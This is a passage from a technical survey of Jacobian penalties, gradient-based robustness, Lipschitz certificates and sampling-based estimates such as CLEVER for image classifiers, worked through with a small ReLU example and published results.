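Training on noisy inputs has a similar effect to the penalty. Suppose the loss is the squared error, and we add noise with mean zero and variance s² to every entry of x. If f is linear over the range of the noise, the average loss rises by exactly s²‖∇ₓf‖_F². Training averages this increase over the training inputs. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) therefore goes too far when it uses this link to conclude that injected noise penalises the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. That constant depends on the most sensitive input anywhere.

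### From double backpropagation to margins

Drucker and LeCun introduced the first penalty of this kind in 1991, to improve performance on new data. They added to the loss the squared length of its gradient with respect to the input. Computing the penalty takes one backward pass, and differentiating it with respect to the weights takes another, so they called the method double backpropagation. Because the gradient of the loss vanishes on examples the network fits perfectly, later methods often penalise the Jacobian of the outputs instead.

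Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, connected the Jacobian to the distance between an input and the nearest input with a different prediction. Let m be the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which moves the output vector by m/√2. So no input change of length up to r can alter the prediction if

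r < m / (√2 · M),

where M is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within distance r of the input. The published formula has √2·m in place of m/√2, which makes the radius twice as large as it should be. For f(x) = x at x = (1, 0), the scores tie at (1/2, 1/2), which is 0.71 away, but the printed formula gives 1.41.

The formula also shows why a small Jacobian means little unless it is compared with the margin. Dividing all the outputs by ten divides both the Jacobian and the margin by ten and leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalty is useful because the training loss counteracts this kind of shrinking by favouring large gaps between the scores.

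For data on a k-dimensional surface, Sokolić and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity proportional to r^(−k/2)/√n, where n is the number of training examples and r is a radius that holds for every training example. The bound doesn't grow with the network's depth or width if r stays the same.

The radius depends on the spectral norm, but differentiating that norm requires a singular value decomposition for every example. Sokolić and colleagues therefore penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training inputs. This gave higher test accuracy in their experiments than weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, and the benefit was largest when data were scarce. A convolutional network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset reached 96.03% with the Jacobian penalty and 94.00% with weight decay. With 50,000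 digits, the figures were 99.35% and 99.10%.

Another of their experiments shows the limits of measuring the Jacobian on training data. They trained fully connected networks of different depths without the penalty and recorded the Jacobian's largest spectral norm over each dataset. As they added layers, this maximum fell on the training set but rose on the test set.

### Estimating the norm from random projections

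The exact penalty needs one backward pass per output, which means a thousand for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this by applying the averaging argument to the outputs instead of the inputs. If v is a random vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the C outputs, then

‖∇ₓf‖_F² = C · average of ‖vᵀ∇ₓf‖².

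The vector vᵀ∇ₓf is the input gradient of the single number v·f(x), so one backward pass computes it without building the Jacobian. Each training step then works as follows:

1. For every example in the batch, draw C normally distributed numbers and divide them by their overall length to get v.
2. Compute v·f(x) and its gradient with respect to x.
3. Square the length of this gradient, multiply by C, and average over the batch.
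4. Multiply the result by λ/2, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, add it to the ordinary loss, and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

(One of the paper's formulas omits the factor C, but its algorithm includes it.) *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already proposed a random projection, and Hoffman and colleagues added an error analysis, proving that the variance of a single estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so one estimate can easily be off by more than its mean. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar examples reduces the typical error to about 12%. The estimate is exact when all C singular values are equal and noisiest when only one is nonzero.

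With one random vector per example, the trained networks were almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty. Training this way took about 1.3 times as long as training without a penalty for a small network on MNIST, and at most about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also projects on the output side, because software can then reuse its ordinary backward pass.

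### What the penalty changed

Hoffman and colleagues compared their penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The norms in the table are Frobenius norms on test images.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
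| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm about thirtyfold on both datasets, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 percentage points. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the largest norm, so a network with a smaller Jacobian does not always perform better on new data.

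On MNIST, the penalty protected against random noise better than weight decay or dropout. It also protected against two strong attacks better than adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has altered. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used a single-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, while one of the test attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.125. On CIFAR-10, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results against that test attack.

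In a single set of runs on ImageNet, the penalty improved resistance to attacks but had no visible effect on resistance to random noise. This is surprising because the penalty measures the average response to noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network was already robust to noise, but they did not test this explanation.

### The Jacobian norm and generalisation

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) examined the same norm without penalising it in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and, in most comparisons, kept only those that classified every training image correctly. Networks with a smaller average norm on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Data augmentation lowered the norm. Training on the full dataset at every step raised it, as did random labels,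 although Dherin and colleagues found that random label errors made the Jacobian smaller.

Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities, and reported that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well. Converting scores to probabilities multiplies the Jacobian of the scores by a matrix that approaches zero as the network becomes confident. A small norm for the Jacobian of the probabilities can therefore result from confident predictions on test images as well as from scores that change slowly with the input.

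### Penalties compared with adversarial training

A first-order argument explains why a Jacobian penalty might replace adversarial training. Suppose the loss changes by at most K times the change in the scores; for cross-entropy, K is at most √2. An attack of length ε then raises the loss by at most about εK‖∇ₓf‖_F. Since 2t ≤ 1 + t² for any number t, this is at most

ε/2 + (ε/2) · K²‖∇ₓf‖_F².

*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* uses this bound to justify the squared Frobenius penalty. For an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Both bounds leave out the error of the linear approximation, so they don't bound the true loss under attack.

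For years, such penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly closed the gap on ImageNet. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the loss's input gradient, computed only on unaltered images. They tested their network, a Swin transformer (a type of image transformer), with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attack columns show accuracy when each pixel could change by up to the stated fraction of the brightness range.

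| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. The penalty's disadvantage grew with the size of the attack, as expected from a method based on a linear approximation. It stayed below ten percentage points in a separate test with changes of up to 32/255. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

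Whether the penalty worked depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their activation function. With ReLU, the penalised network reached 6.82% accuracy under attack and 16.94% on unaltered images. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, it reached 30.00% and 60.34%. Adversarial training worked with either function, giving 31.60% and 32.64% under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure with ReLU to sudden jumps in the network's gradient, because of which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

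In the running example, the penalty misses a large gradient close to x = (3, 4). The third unit is off at x, and small changes to its weights and bias leave the input gradient at (1, −2), so gradient descent on the penalty does not reduce the outgoing weight of 100. Yet raising x₁ by slightly more than 0.05 switches the unit on and changes the gradient to (101, −2). If we replace ReLU with GELU, the third unit has a slope of 0.46 at its current value of −0.05. The gradient at x is then about (47, −2), and the penalty reduces the large weight.

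A penalty can reduce the Jacobian at the data in ReLU networks, as it did in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The difficulty with ReLU arises when the penalty must be strong enough to match adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

Both the direction and the length of the gradient affect robustness to attack. In another experiment, a network was trained so that the gradients of its class scores concentrated on the edges in each image, with no penalty on their length. Its accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 was 35.02%, compared with zero after ordinary training.

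Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise a different quantity, the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which belongs to the most sensitive score. If no row is longer than R, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 2R‖δ‖ to first order, however many classes there are. Their algorithm uses random vectors to find the row that is probably longest, then computes its length exactly. An earlier method could choose the wrong row. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it returns 1 instead of 2 in at least 29.5% of runs. Tsyganov and colleagues report better generalisation than with earlier Jacobian penalties, including that of Hoffman and colleagues.

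*DREG* (2026) returns to penalising each layer separately, combining the slope of each unit with the length of its row of weights. Researchers first used layer-by-layer penalties to save computation. Hoffman and colleagues object that such penalties constrain a network more than necessary, because a product of matrices can be small even when the individual matrices are not.

### Lower bounds on the gradient

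No penalty can make a useful classifier insensitive everywhere. If a network with one output gives +1 at one input and −1 at another, its gradient must have length at least 2/D somewhere on the line between them, where D is the distance between the two inputs. This minimum is small when the classes are far apart, and networks with random weights are much more sensitive than it requires.

Proofs published between 2020 and 2023 showed that random fully connected networks have adversarial examples very close to a given input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to convolutional networks with two classes. For an input x with d entries, most of them not close to zero, they prove that a single step along the gradient, of length ‖x‖/√d up to a constant factor, flips the prediction with probability at least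 95% over the random weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖/√d is about ‖x‖/55. Up to constants, no shorter change is enough in general, because even a random weighted sum of the inputs usually needs a change of this order to reverse its sign.

The proof scales the inputs so that no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. It then establishes three facts, each with high probability, for constants a and C that do not depend on d:

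- the output at x is at most a in absolute value;
- the gradient at x has length at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x.

If we move from x in a straight line along the gradient, in the direction that brings the output towards zero, the output changes at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. After a distance of 2a/C, it has changed by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign has flipped.

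The proof of the second fact uses the Frobenius norm. The last layer multiplies the N outputs of the convolutional part by random weights with variance 1/N. Averaged over these weights, the squared length of the network's gradient is ‖A‖_F²/N, where A is the Jacobian of the convolutional part. To show that ‖A‖_F is large, Daniely and Mehalel use the fact that ‖A‖_F² is the average of ‖Ar‖² over vectors r whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. They follow such a vector through the network and show that no layer shrinks it by more than a constant factor. The average response to random changes thus gives the lower bound used to prove that a much more damaging change exists.

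The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would cover it. The theorem also covers only random weights before training, and training can change the gradient greatly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two published Swin transformers of the same size, one trained normally and one adversarially. The sum of the absolute entries of the loss's input gradient averaged 3,892 for the first and 37 for the second.

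## From the derivative at one point to a guarantee for a neighbourhood

To prove that a small step flips a random network's prediction, Daniely and Mehalel had to limit how much the gradient changes near x. A proof that no small step flips a prediction needs a similar limit, as the running example shows. At x = (3, 4) the output is −5 and the gradient has length 2.24. If the output never changed faster than this, the input would have to move at least 5/2.24 = 2.24 for the output to reach zero. Using the outer-product bound of 2.83 instead gives a smaller distance, 5/2.83 = 1.77. Both distances are far too large, because the nearest input with an output of zero is only 0.099 away. Raising x₁ by 0.1 switches the third unit on, with an output of 0.05, and the network's output becomes 3.1 − 8 + 5 = 0.1.

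The third unit is off at x, so it contributes nothing to any derivative there, whether with respect to the inputs, the weights or the biases. Suppose its outgoing weight is K instead of 100, and it switches on when x₁ has risen by s instead of 0.05. The output then reaches zero when x₁ has risen by

(5 + Ks) / (1 + K).

For K = 10,000 and s = 0.001 this distance is 0.0015, but the output and all its derivatives at x are the same as before. We can make the distance as short as we like by choosing K and s. So no formula that uses only the output and its derivatives at x can guarantee a radius above zero for every network.

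### The largest derivative along the way

A valid limit has to take in every point between x and x + δ. Move along the straight line between them, so that the position is x + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1. At each moment the output changes at the rate ∇ₓf(x + tδ) δ, and adding up these changes gives

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓf(x + tδ) δ dt.

As Sokolić and colleagues put it, the change in the output is exactly δ multiplied by the average Jacobian on the segment. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, and the vector ∇ₓf(x + tδ) δ is at most ‖∇ₓf(x + tδ)‖₂‖δ‖ long. Therefore

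‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ · max_(0≤t≤1) ‖∇ₓf(x + tδ)‖₂.

This is the mean-value inequality. It holds for δ of any size, because the derivation contains no linear approximation.

For δ = (0.1, 0) in the example, the slope along the path is 1 for the first half and 101 for the second. The average slope is 51, so the output changes by 0.1 · 51 = 5.1, from −5 to 0.1. The longest gradient on the path is (101, −2), with length 101.02, so the inequality allows a change of up to about 10.1. The standard mean value theorem doesn't apply here, because the slope jumps from 1 to 101 and is never exactly 51. The inequality still holds because it relies only on the average slope being no greater than the maximum.

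We can also use the inequality in reverse, to infer a large gradient from a rapid change. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin of a ResNet-56, a convolutional residual network, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the gap between the two scores must have had a gradient of length at least 10.2/0.07, or about 146, somewhere along the way.

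### Kinks and regions

The derivation assumes that the output has a derivative everywhere on the path, but a ReLU network has none where a unit's input is exactly zero. Along a straight line, each unit's input is continuous and piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces. We can therefore cut the path wherever a unit switches on or off and apply the formula to each part. Because the output is continuous, the changes over the parts add up to the total change.

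A path can also run along a kink. In the example, the third unit's input is zero everywhere on the line x₁ = 3.05. A unit whose input stays at zero has a constant output, so it adds nothing to the change, and the formula is right whatever slope the software assigns to the unit. Sokolić and colleagues set the slope to 0 and argue that this is harmless because the kinks take up no volume in the input space. That argument doesn't apply to a path along a kink, since a line segment takes up no volume either.

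In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) handle kinks with Clarke's generalised gradient. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. On the line x₁ = 3.05, near x₂ = 4, it contains every vector between (1, −2) and (101, −2). None is longer than 101.02, so including the kink doesn't raise the maximum. Luo and colleagues state their formula for local Lipschitz constants only for convex functions, which would exclude many ReLU networks, including the example, because of its −h₂ term. Cutting the path into pieces doesn't require the function to be convex.

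The region must be convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. On such a region, the largest gradient norm of a function with one output equals its local Lipschitz constant. A ball around x is convex, and so is the part of the ball in which every pixel stays within its permitted range. A finite set of test images is not convex, so small derivatives at all of them do not limit how much the output changes between the images.

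### From a gradient bound to a certificate

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the mean-value inequality into a certificate for individual inputs. Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. For j to win, an input change must reduce the gap f_c − f_j to zero. As long as the input stays within a distance R of x, the gap can fall by at most ‖δ‖ times the length of its largest gradient in that ball. The prediction therefore stays the same for every δ shorter than

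min{ R, min_(j≠c) (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / max_(‖y−x‖≤R) ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ }.

The certified radius can't exceed R, because the gradient bound holds only within the ball of radius R. Every choice of R gives a valid certificate, so we can choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. The theorem holds whatever the source of δ, so it covers noise and sensor faults as well as attacks.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved the theorem for functions with continuous derivatives and, in their experiments, replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation. The piecewise argument extends the theorem to ReLU. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the certificate equals the true distance to the nearest change of class. The theorem also holds for other norms of the input change, provided we measure the gradient in the dual norm.

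With a single output, the gap is |f(x)|, which is 5 in the example. The gradient is longest where all three units are on, and a ball that extends past x₁ = 3.05 contains such points. Dividing the gap by the gradient's length there gives a radius of 5/101.02 = 0.0495. A smaller ball gives a slightly larger radius. With R = 0.05, the third unit stays off throughout the ball, so the largest gradient has length 2.24. The quotient is then also 2.24, which exceeds R, so the certified radius is R = 0.05.

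Both certificates are about half the true distance of 0.099 because they use the maximum gradient on the path instead of the average, as if the output could change at the steepest rate from the start. Over the first 0.05, the output can change by at most 0.05 · 2.24 = 0.11. The remaining change of 4.89 requires a further distance of at least 4.89/101.02 = 0.048, so the guaranteed radius becomes 0.098. This refinement takes more work than the theorem because it needs a separate gradient bound for each distance from x.

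### One constant for all inputs

If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector over the entire input space, no ball is needed. L can take the place of the largest local Jacobian in the radius from the work of Sokolić and colleagues, which gives the global certificate

margin / (√2 · L).

Brau and colleagues emphasise that, once L is known, computing this certificate takes only a single evaluation of the network to find the margin. They also show that a large margin by itself is weak evidence of robustness. At the image where the ResNet-56 lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certificate of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

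The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls as fast as the other rises. Suppose we turn the example into a two-score classifier by giving the negative class the score −f and the positive class the score 0. The margin is 5 and L is 101.02, so the global certificate is 0.035. With the scores −f/2 and f/2, the predictions and the margin are the same, but L is smaller by a factor of √2, so the certificate is 0.0495. The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko gives the same radius for both classifiers because it uses the gradient of the gap, which is unaffected by changes common to both scores.

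A global constant also has to bound the gradient at the steepest place in the input space, even if that place is far from the input. At the input (1, 4) the example's output is −7, so dividing by 101.02 gives a radius of 0.069. But the third unit stays off within a distance of 2.05, and the gradient's length there is at most 2.24. The local certificate is therefore 2.05, which is thirty times the global radius and close to the true distance of 2.10. Hein and Andriushchenko expect this pattern in good classifiers, because an ideal classifier is almost flat within each class and changes steeply between classes. In their experiments, local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than those derived from global bounds on the separate scores.

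Some networks have no global constant. An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying them together, so its derivative can grow without limit as the tokens grow. Brau and colleagues therefore exclude standard attention from the global theorem. The derivative is still bounded within any fixed ball, so a local certificate remains possible in principle.

Where L exists, its exact value is usually unknown, so the certificate has to use an upper bound instead. The simplest is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is valid because ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. In the example, this product is 2 · 100.01 = 200.02, which reduces the certificate to 5/200.02 = 0.025. The product is about twice the true constant because W_1 stretches most along x₂, while W_2 responds most to the third unit, which depends only on x₁.

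Frobenius norms are easier to compute but make the radius even smaller. In the example, their product is 245 and the certificate is 0.020. Sokolić and colleagues show that the gap between the two products can grow with depth. If the weight matrices have size M × M and perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of spectral norms is 1 for any number of layers, but the product of Frobenius norms is M^(L/2) for L layers, which is ten billion for ten layers of 100 units.

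### Making the outer-product bound a certificate

The first-layer inequality holds at every input, provided we use the weight derivative at that input. Its largest value over a ball is therefore a valid limit on the gradient throughout the ball. Since the input's length cancels, we can write the result with the backward signal alone:

max_(‖y−x‖≤R) ‖∇ₓf(y)‖_F ≤ ‖W_1‖₂ · max_(‖y−x‖≤R) ‖J_1(y)‖_F.

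In the example, J_1 is (1, −1, 100) wherever all the units are on. For a ball that extends past x₁ = 3.05, the limit is therefore 2 · 100.01 = 200.02, and the certificate is 0.025. This equals the radius from the product of layer norms, because J_1 equals W_2 when every unit is on. For R = 0.05, J_1 stays at (1, −1, 0) and the limit is 2.83. The quotient is 1.77, the same number that gave a false guarantee at the start, but the certificate is only 0.05 because the theorem caps the radius at R, the radius of the ball in which the bound is proved.

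The proof is easy in this case because the third unit switches on only if x₁ rises by at least 0.05, which no step shorter than 0.05 can do. In a deep network, the inputs to later units depend on earlier ones, so showing which units can switch takes special methods for computing gradient bounds. Measuring the outer-product bound at many points in the ball is not enough, because sampling and attacks can find a large gradient but can't prove that none exists.

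Once we know which values J_1 can take in the ball, we can multiply each by W_1 to get the input gradient itself, whose norm never exceeds the outer-product bound. Using weight derivatives therefore saves little work when the aim is a certificate. It helps if a proof about the weights already exists, as with the earlier guarantee of 0.05, which came from the example's tolerance to weight changes. That guarantee was sound because it covered every change to W_1 up to a given size. A flat minimum by itself doesn't provide such a proof, because sharpness measures derivatives only at the trained weights.

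### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees that it assigns the same wrong class to every image within the radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly. In use, the right answer is unknown, and as Brau and colleagues point out, no current method can certify correctness.

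An attacked input can also have a certificate. Suppose someone moves x in the example from (3, 4) to (3.2, 4). The output becomes 3.2 − 8 + 15 = 10.2, which flips the predicted class. The new input has a certified radius of 10.2/101.02 = 0.10, twice the original's. Both certificates still hold, because the attack moved the input by 0.2, well outside both radii. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) did this on ImageNet, using changes too small to notice to make certified models choose a wrong class with a larger certified radius than the original class had. The defences they bypassed included DensePure, which removes noise from an image before classifying it.

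*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. It describes a "paradox of detection without distinction", in which certificates exist for wrong and attacked inputs as well as for correct ones, so a user cannot tell from a certificate which kind of input the system has received. It also argues that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they have.

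One reply is that the theorems rule out every successful attack up to a stated size on an input that the network classifies correctly, which no amount of testing can do, and that they were never meant to detect attacks. This reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't solve the user's problem.

Certificates can help detect attacks if we assume that an attack changes the input by at most ε. Suppose an attacker alters a correctly classified input and changes its predicted class. If the altered input had a certificate longer than ε, the original would lie within that radius and have the same predicted class, so the attack would have failed. Every successful attack therefore produces an input whose certificate is at most ε, and a system that rejects all such inputs will catch every one of these attacks.

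*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds a detector on this link between the margin and the permitted size of an attack. For networks with a known global Lipschitz constant, the guarantee covers every attack up to that size. For ordinary pretrained classifiers, the detector uses a local estimate of the constant instead. It then rejects far fewer unaltered inputs, but certifies a detection only when the estimate is large enough. The paper therefore reports the share of successful attacks that the detector both rejects and certifies.

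This kind of detection can produce false alarms. With ε = 0.1, the detector would reject the unaltered x in the example, because x has a certificate of only 0.05. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker stays within the limit, so it answers the complaint about distinction only for attacks up to that size. Vo and colleagues showed that an attack can exceed a certified radius and still be invisible.

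### The kind of change and the arithmetic

The certified radius applies only to the distance measure in which it is stated. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of about 55ε, so a Euclidean certificate of 0.24 covers changes to every value only up to about 0.0043, or roughly 1/255 of the brightness range. Such certificates also give little protection against rotations and translations, which can move an image a large Euclidean distance even when they look trivial. If a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the boundary by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, a distance of √96 ≈ 9.8, which is about forty times the certified radius.

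The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while deployed programs round their results. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray built a certifier that is formally proved correct, and found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying networks with global Lipschitz bounds. In one demonstration, a model had certificates of radius 1.58 for 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. The certificates failed because the program had not computed a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which the theorem requires.

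## What sampling and attack tests can and cannot establish

One successful attack per image was enough to refute the faulty MNIST certificates. A successful attack proves that the safe radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, is no larger than the size of the change it made to the input. If an attack fails, it doesn't bound the safe radius, because a better search might have succeeded.

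In the running example, moving x = (3, 4) a distance of 0.15 along its gradient raises the output from −5 to about −2.96. This attack fails because the output stays negative, even though the safe radius is only 0.099. Raising x₁ by 0.1 does change the sign. Given this attack and the certificate of 0.0495, the safe radius is between 0.0495 and 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state it as a pair of inequalities:

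certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no change up to a stated size alters the prediction. When all three figures refer to the same size, certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy under attack. In one row of the CIFAR-10 results, certified accuracy (55.89%) is higher than accuracy under attack (47.45%) because the certificates cover changes of length up to 36/255, about 0.14, while the attacks could use changes of up to 0.5.

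### Tested and verified accuracy on the same networks

*Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) reports both limits for several CIFAR-10 networks when each pixel value can change by up to 2/255. Han and Kim ran a standard attack with 100 restarts. They also ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the prediction, on the first 1,000 test images with a time limit of 300 seconds. The networks include CNN-B, a small convolutional network, and ConvHuge, which has 17 million parameters.

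| Network and training | No attack | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvHuge, adversarial | 89.56% | 74.06% | 0.20% |
| ConvBig, adversarial | 86.76% | 73.98% | 1.5% |
| CNN-B, adversarial | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| CNN-B, certified (MTL-IBP) | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% |
| CNN-B, certified (CTBench) | 70.99% | 61.06% | 58.30% |

For ConvHuge, these results show only that the true robust accuracy is between 0.2% and 74%. The attack may have missed many adversarial examples, or the verifier may have failed to prove that many robust inputs are robust.

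Certified training, which puts bounds on the outputs over a whole region into the training loss, narrowed the gap between the attack and verifier results to between three and five percentage points. The attack results for the three CNN-B networks are nearly the same, but the verifier proved over 20 points more for the two with certified training than for the adversarially trained one. We therefore know much more about the robustness of those two, but we can't conclude that certified training made CNN-B more robust, because the true figure for the adversarially trained network could be as high as 63%.

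### Estimating the steepest gradient from samples

A certificate needs the largest gradient in a ball around the input. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, and a tempting alternative is to measure the gradient at many random points. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score, CLEVER, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. For an input x, its predicted class c and another class j, the method works as follows:

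1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around x.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the gap f_c − f_j, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a curve to the maxima and use its upper end point as an estimate of the largest gradient in the ball.
5. Divide the gap at x by this estimate. The score is the quotient or R, whichever is smaller.

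This is the certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko with an estimate in place of the proved maximum. The fourth step matters because the largest sampled gradient can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large and may include inputs that the network classifies differently.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how close a sampled maximum is to the true one, and they use extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the sampled maximum. If the maxima of larger and larger batches, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end point. In statistical tests, the reverse Weibull was consistent with the sampled maxima for nearly all images.

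These tests only check the fit to gradients that the sampling found, so a steep region that no sample reached does not affect the curve. Strictly speaking, ReLU networks also fail the theorem's condition, because the gradient takes only finitely many values in the ball. The maximum of a large enough batch is almost always the largest of these values, and no rescaling gives its distribution the form of one of the three families. A smooth curve may still fit well at practical batch sizes, but the theorem no longer justifies the extrapolation.

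In the CLEVER experiments, the score was sometimes an overestimate. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it exceeded the length of a known successful attack for up to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on the Inception-v3 images. It was larger for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score was 0.599 and the average successful attack had a length of 0.262, with the runner-up class as the target.

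An older method that estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of random points did much worse. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network and the runner-up class, it gave an average radius of 2.195, although attacks succeeded with perturbations averaging 0.188 in length. The slope between two random points measures only the gradient's component along the line between them, which in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 1/55 of the gradient's length.

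### Why random points miss steep regions

The running example shows how sampling fails in many dimensions if we add 3,070 inputs that the network ignores, giving it as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image provides. The output, the gradient's length and the safe radius of 0.099 stay the same. We then sample from a ball of radius R = 0.1 around x. The third unit switches on only where x₁ has risen by more than 0.05, half the radius.

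We can bound the share of the ball where this happens. Take a point that lies a distance a > R/2 out along x₁ and a distance b from the x₁ direction, with a² + b² ≤ R². Its squared distance from the point exactly half a radius out along x₁ is

(a − R/2)² + b² = a² + b² − aR + R²/4 ≤ R² − R²/2 + R²/4 = 0.75R².

The whole steep part of the ball therefore fits into a smaller ball of radius √0.75 · R. In 3,072 dimensions, volume is proportional to the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the steep part's share of the volume is at most

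(√0.75)^3072 = 0.75^1536 ≈ 10⁻¹⁹².

Taking 512,000 samples barely changes such odds. Every sampled gradient would have length 2.24, the quotient would be 5/2.24 = 2.24, and the score would be R = 0.1, just above the safe radius. With R = 0.2, the steep part begins a quarter of the radius out and its share is still at most 10⁻⁴³, so the score would be 0.2, twice the safe radius.

With R = 5, as in the CLEVER experiments, sampling would find the correct certificate. The third unit is on in almost 30% of the ball, so the samples would include gradients of length 101.02, and dividing 5 by this length gives 0.0495. However, only 0.99^3072 of the ball's volume, or about 4 · 10⁻¹⁴, lies within 99% of its radius, so practically every sample is at least 4.95 away from x. Sampling would therefore miss a steep region confined to the immediate surroundings of x, which determine whether a small attack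 succeeds.

An attack that follows the gradient moves the input in a chosen direction, so it can succeed where random sampling fails. In the extended example, moving x by 0.22 along the gradient changes the prediction, as it does with two inputs. The extra inputs don't affect the attack because their gradient entries are zero.

### When gradients are hidden

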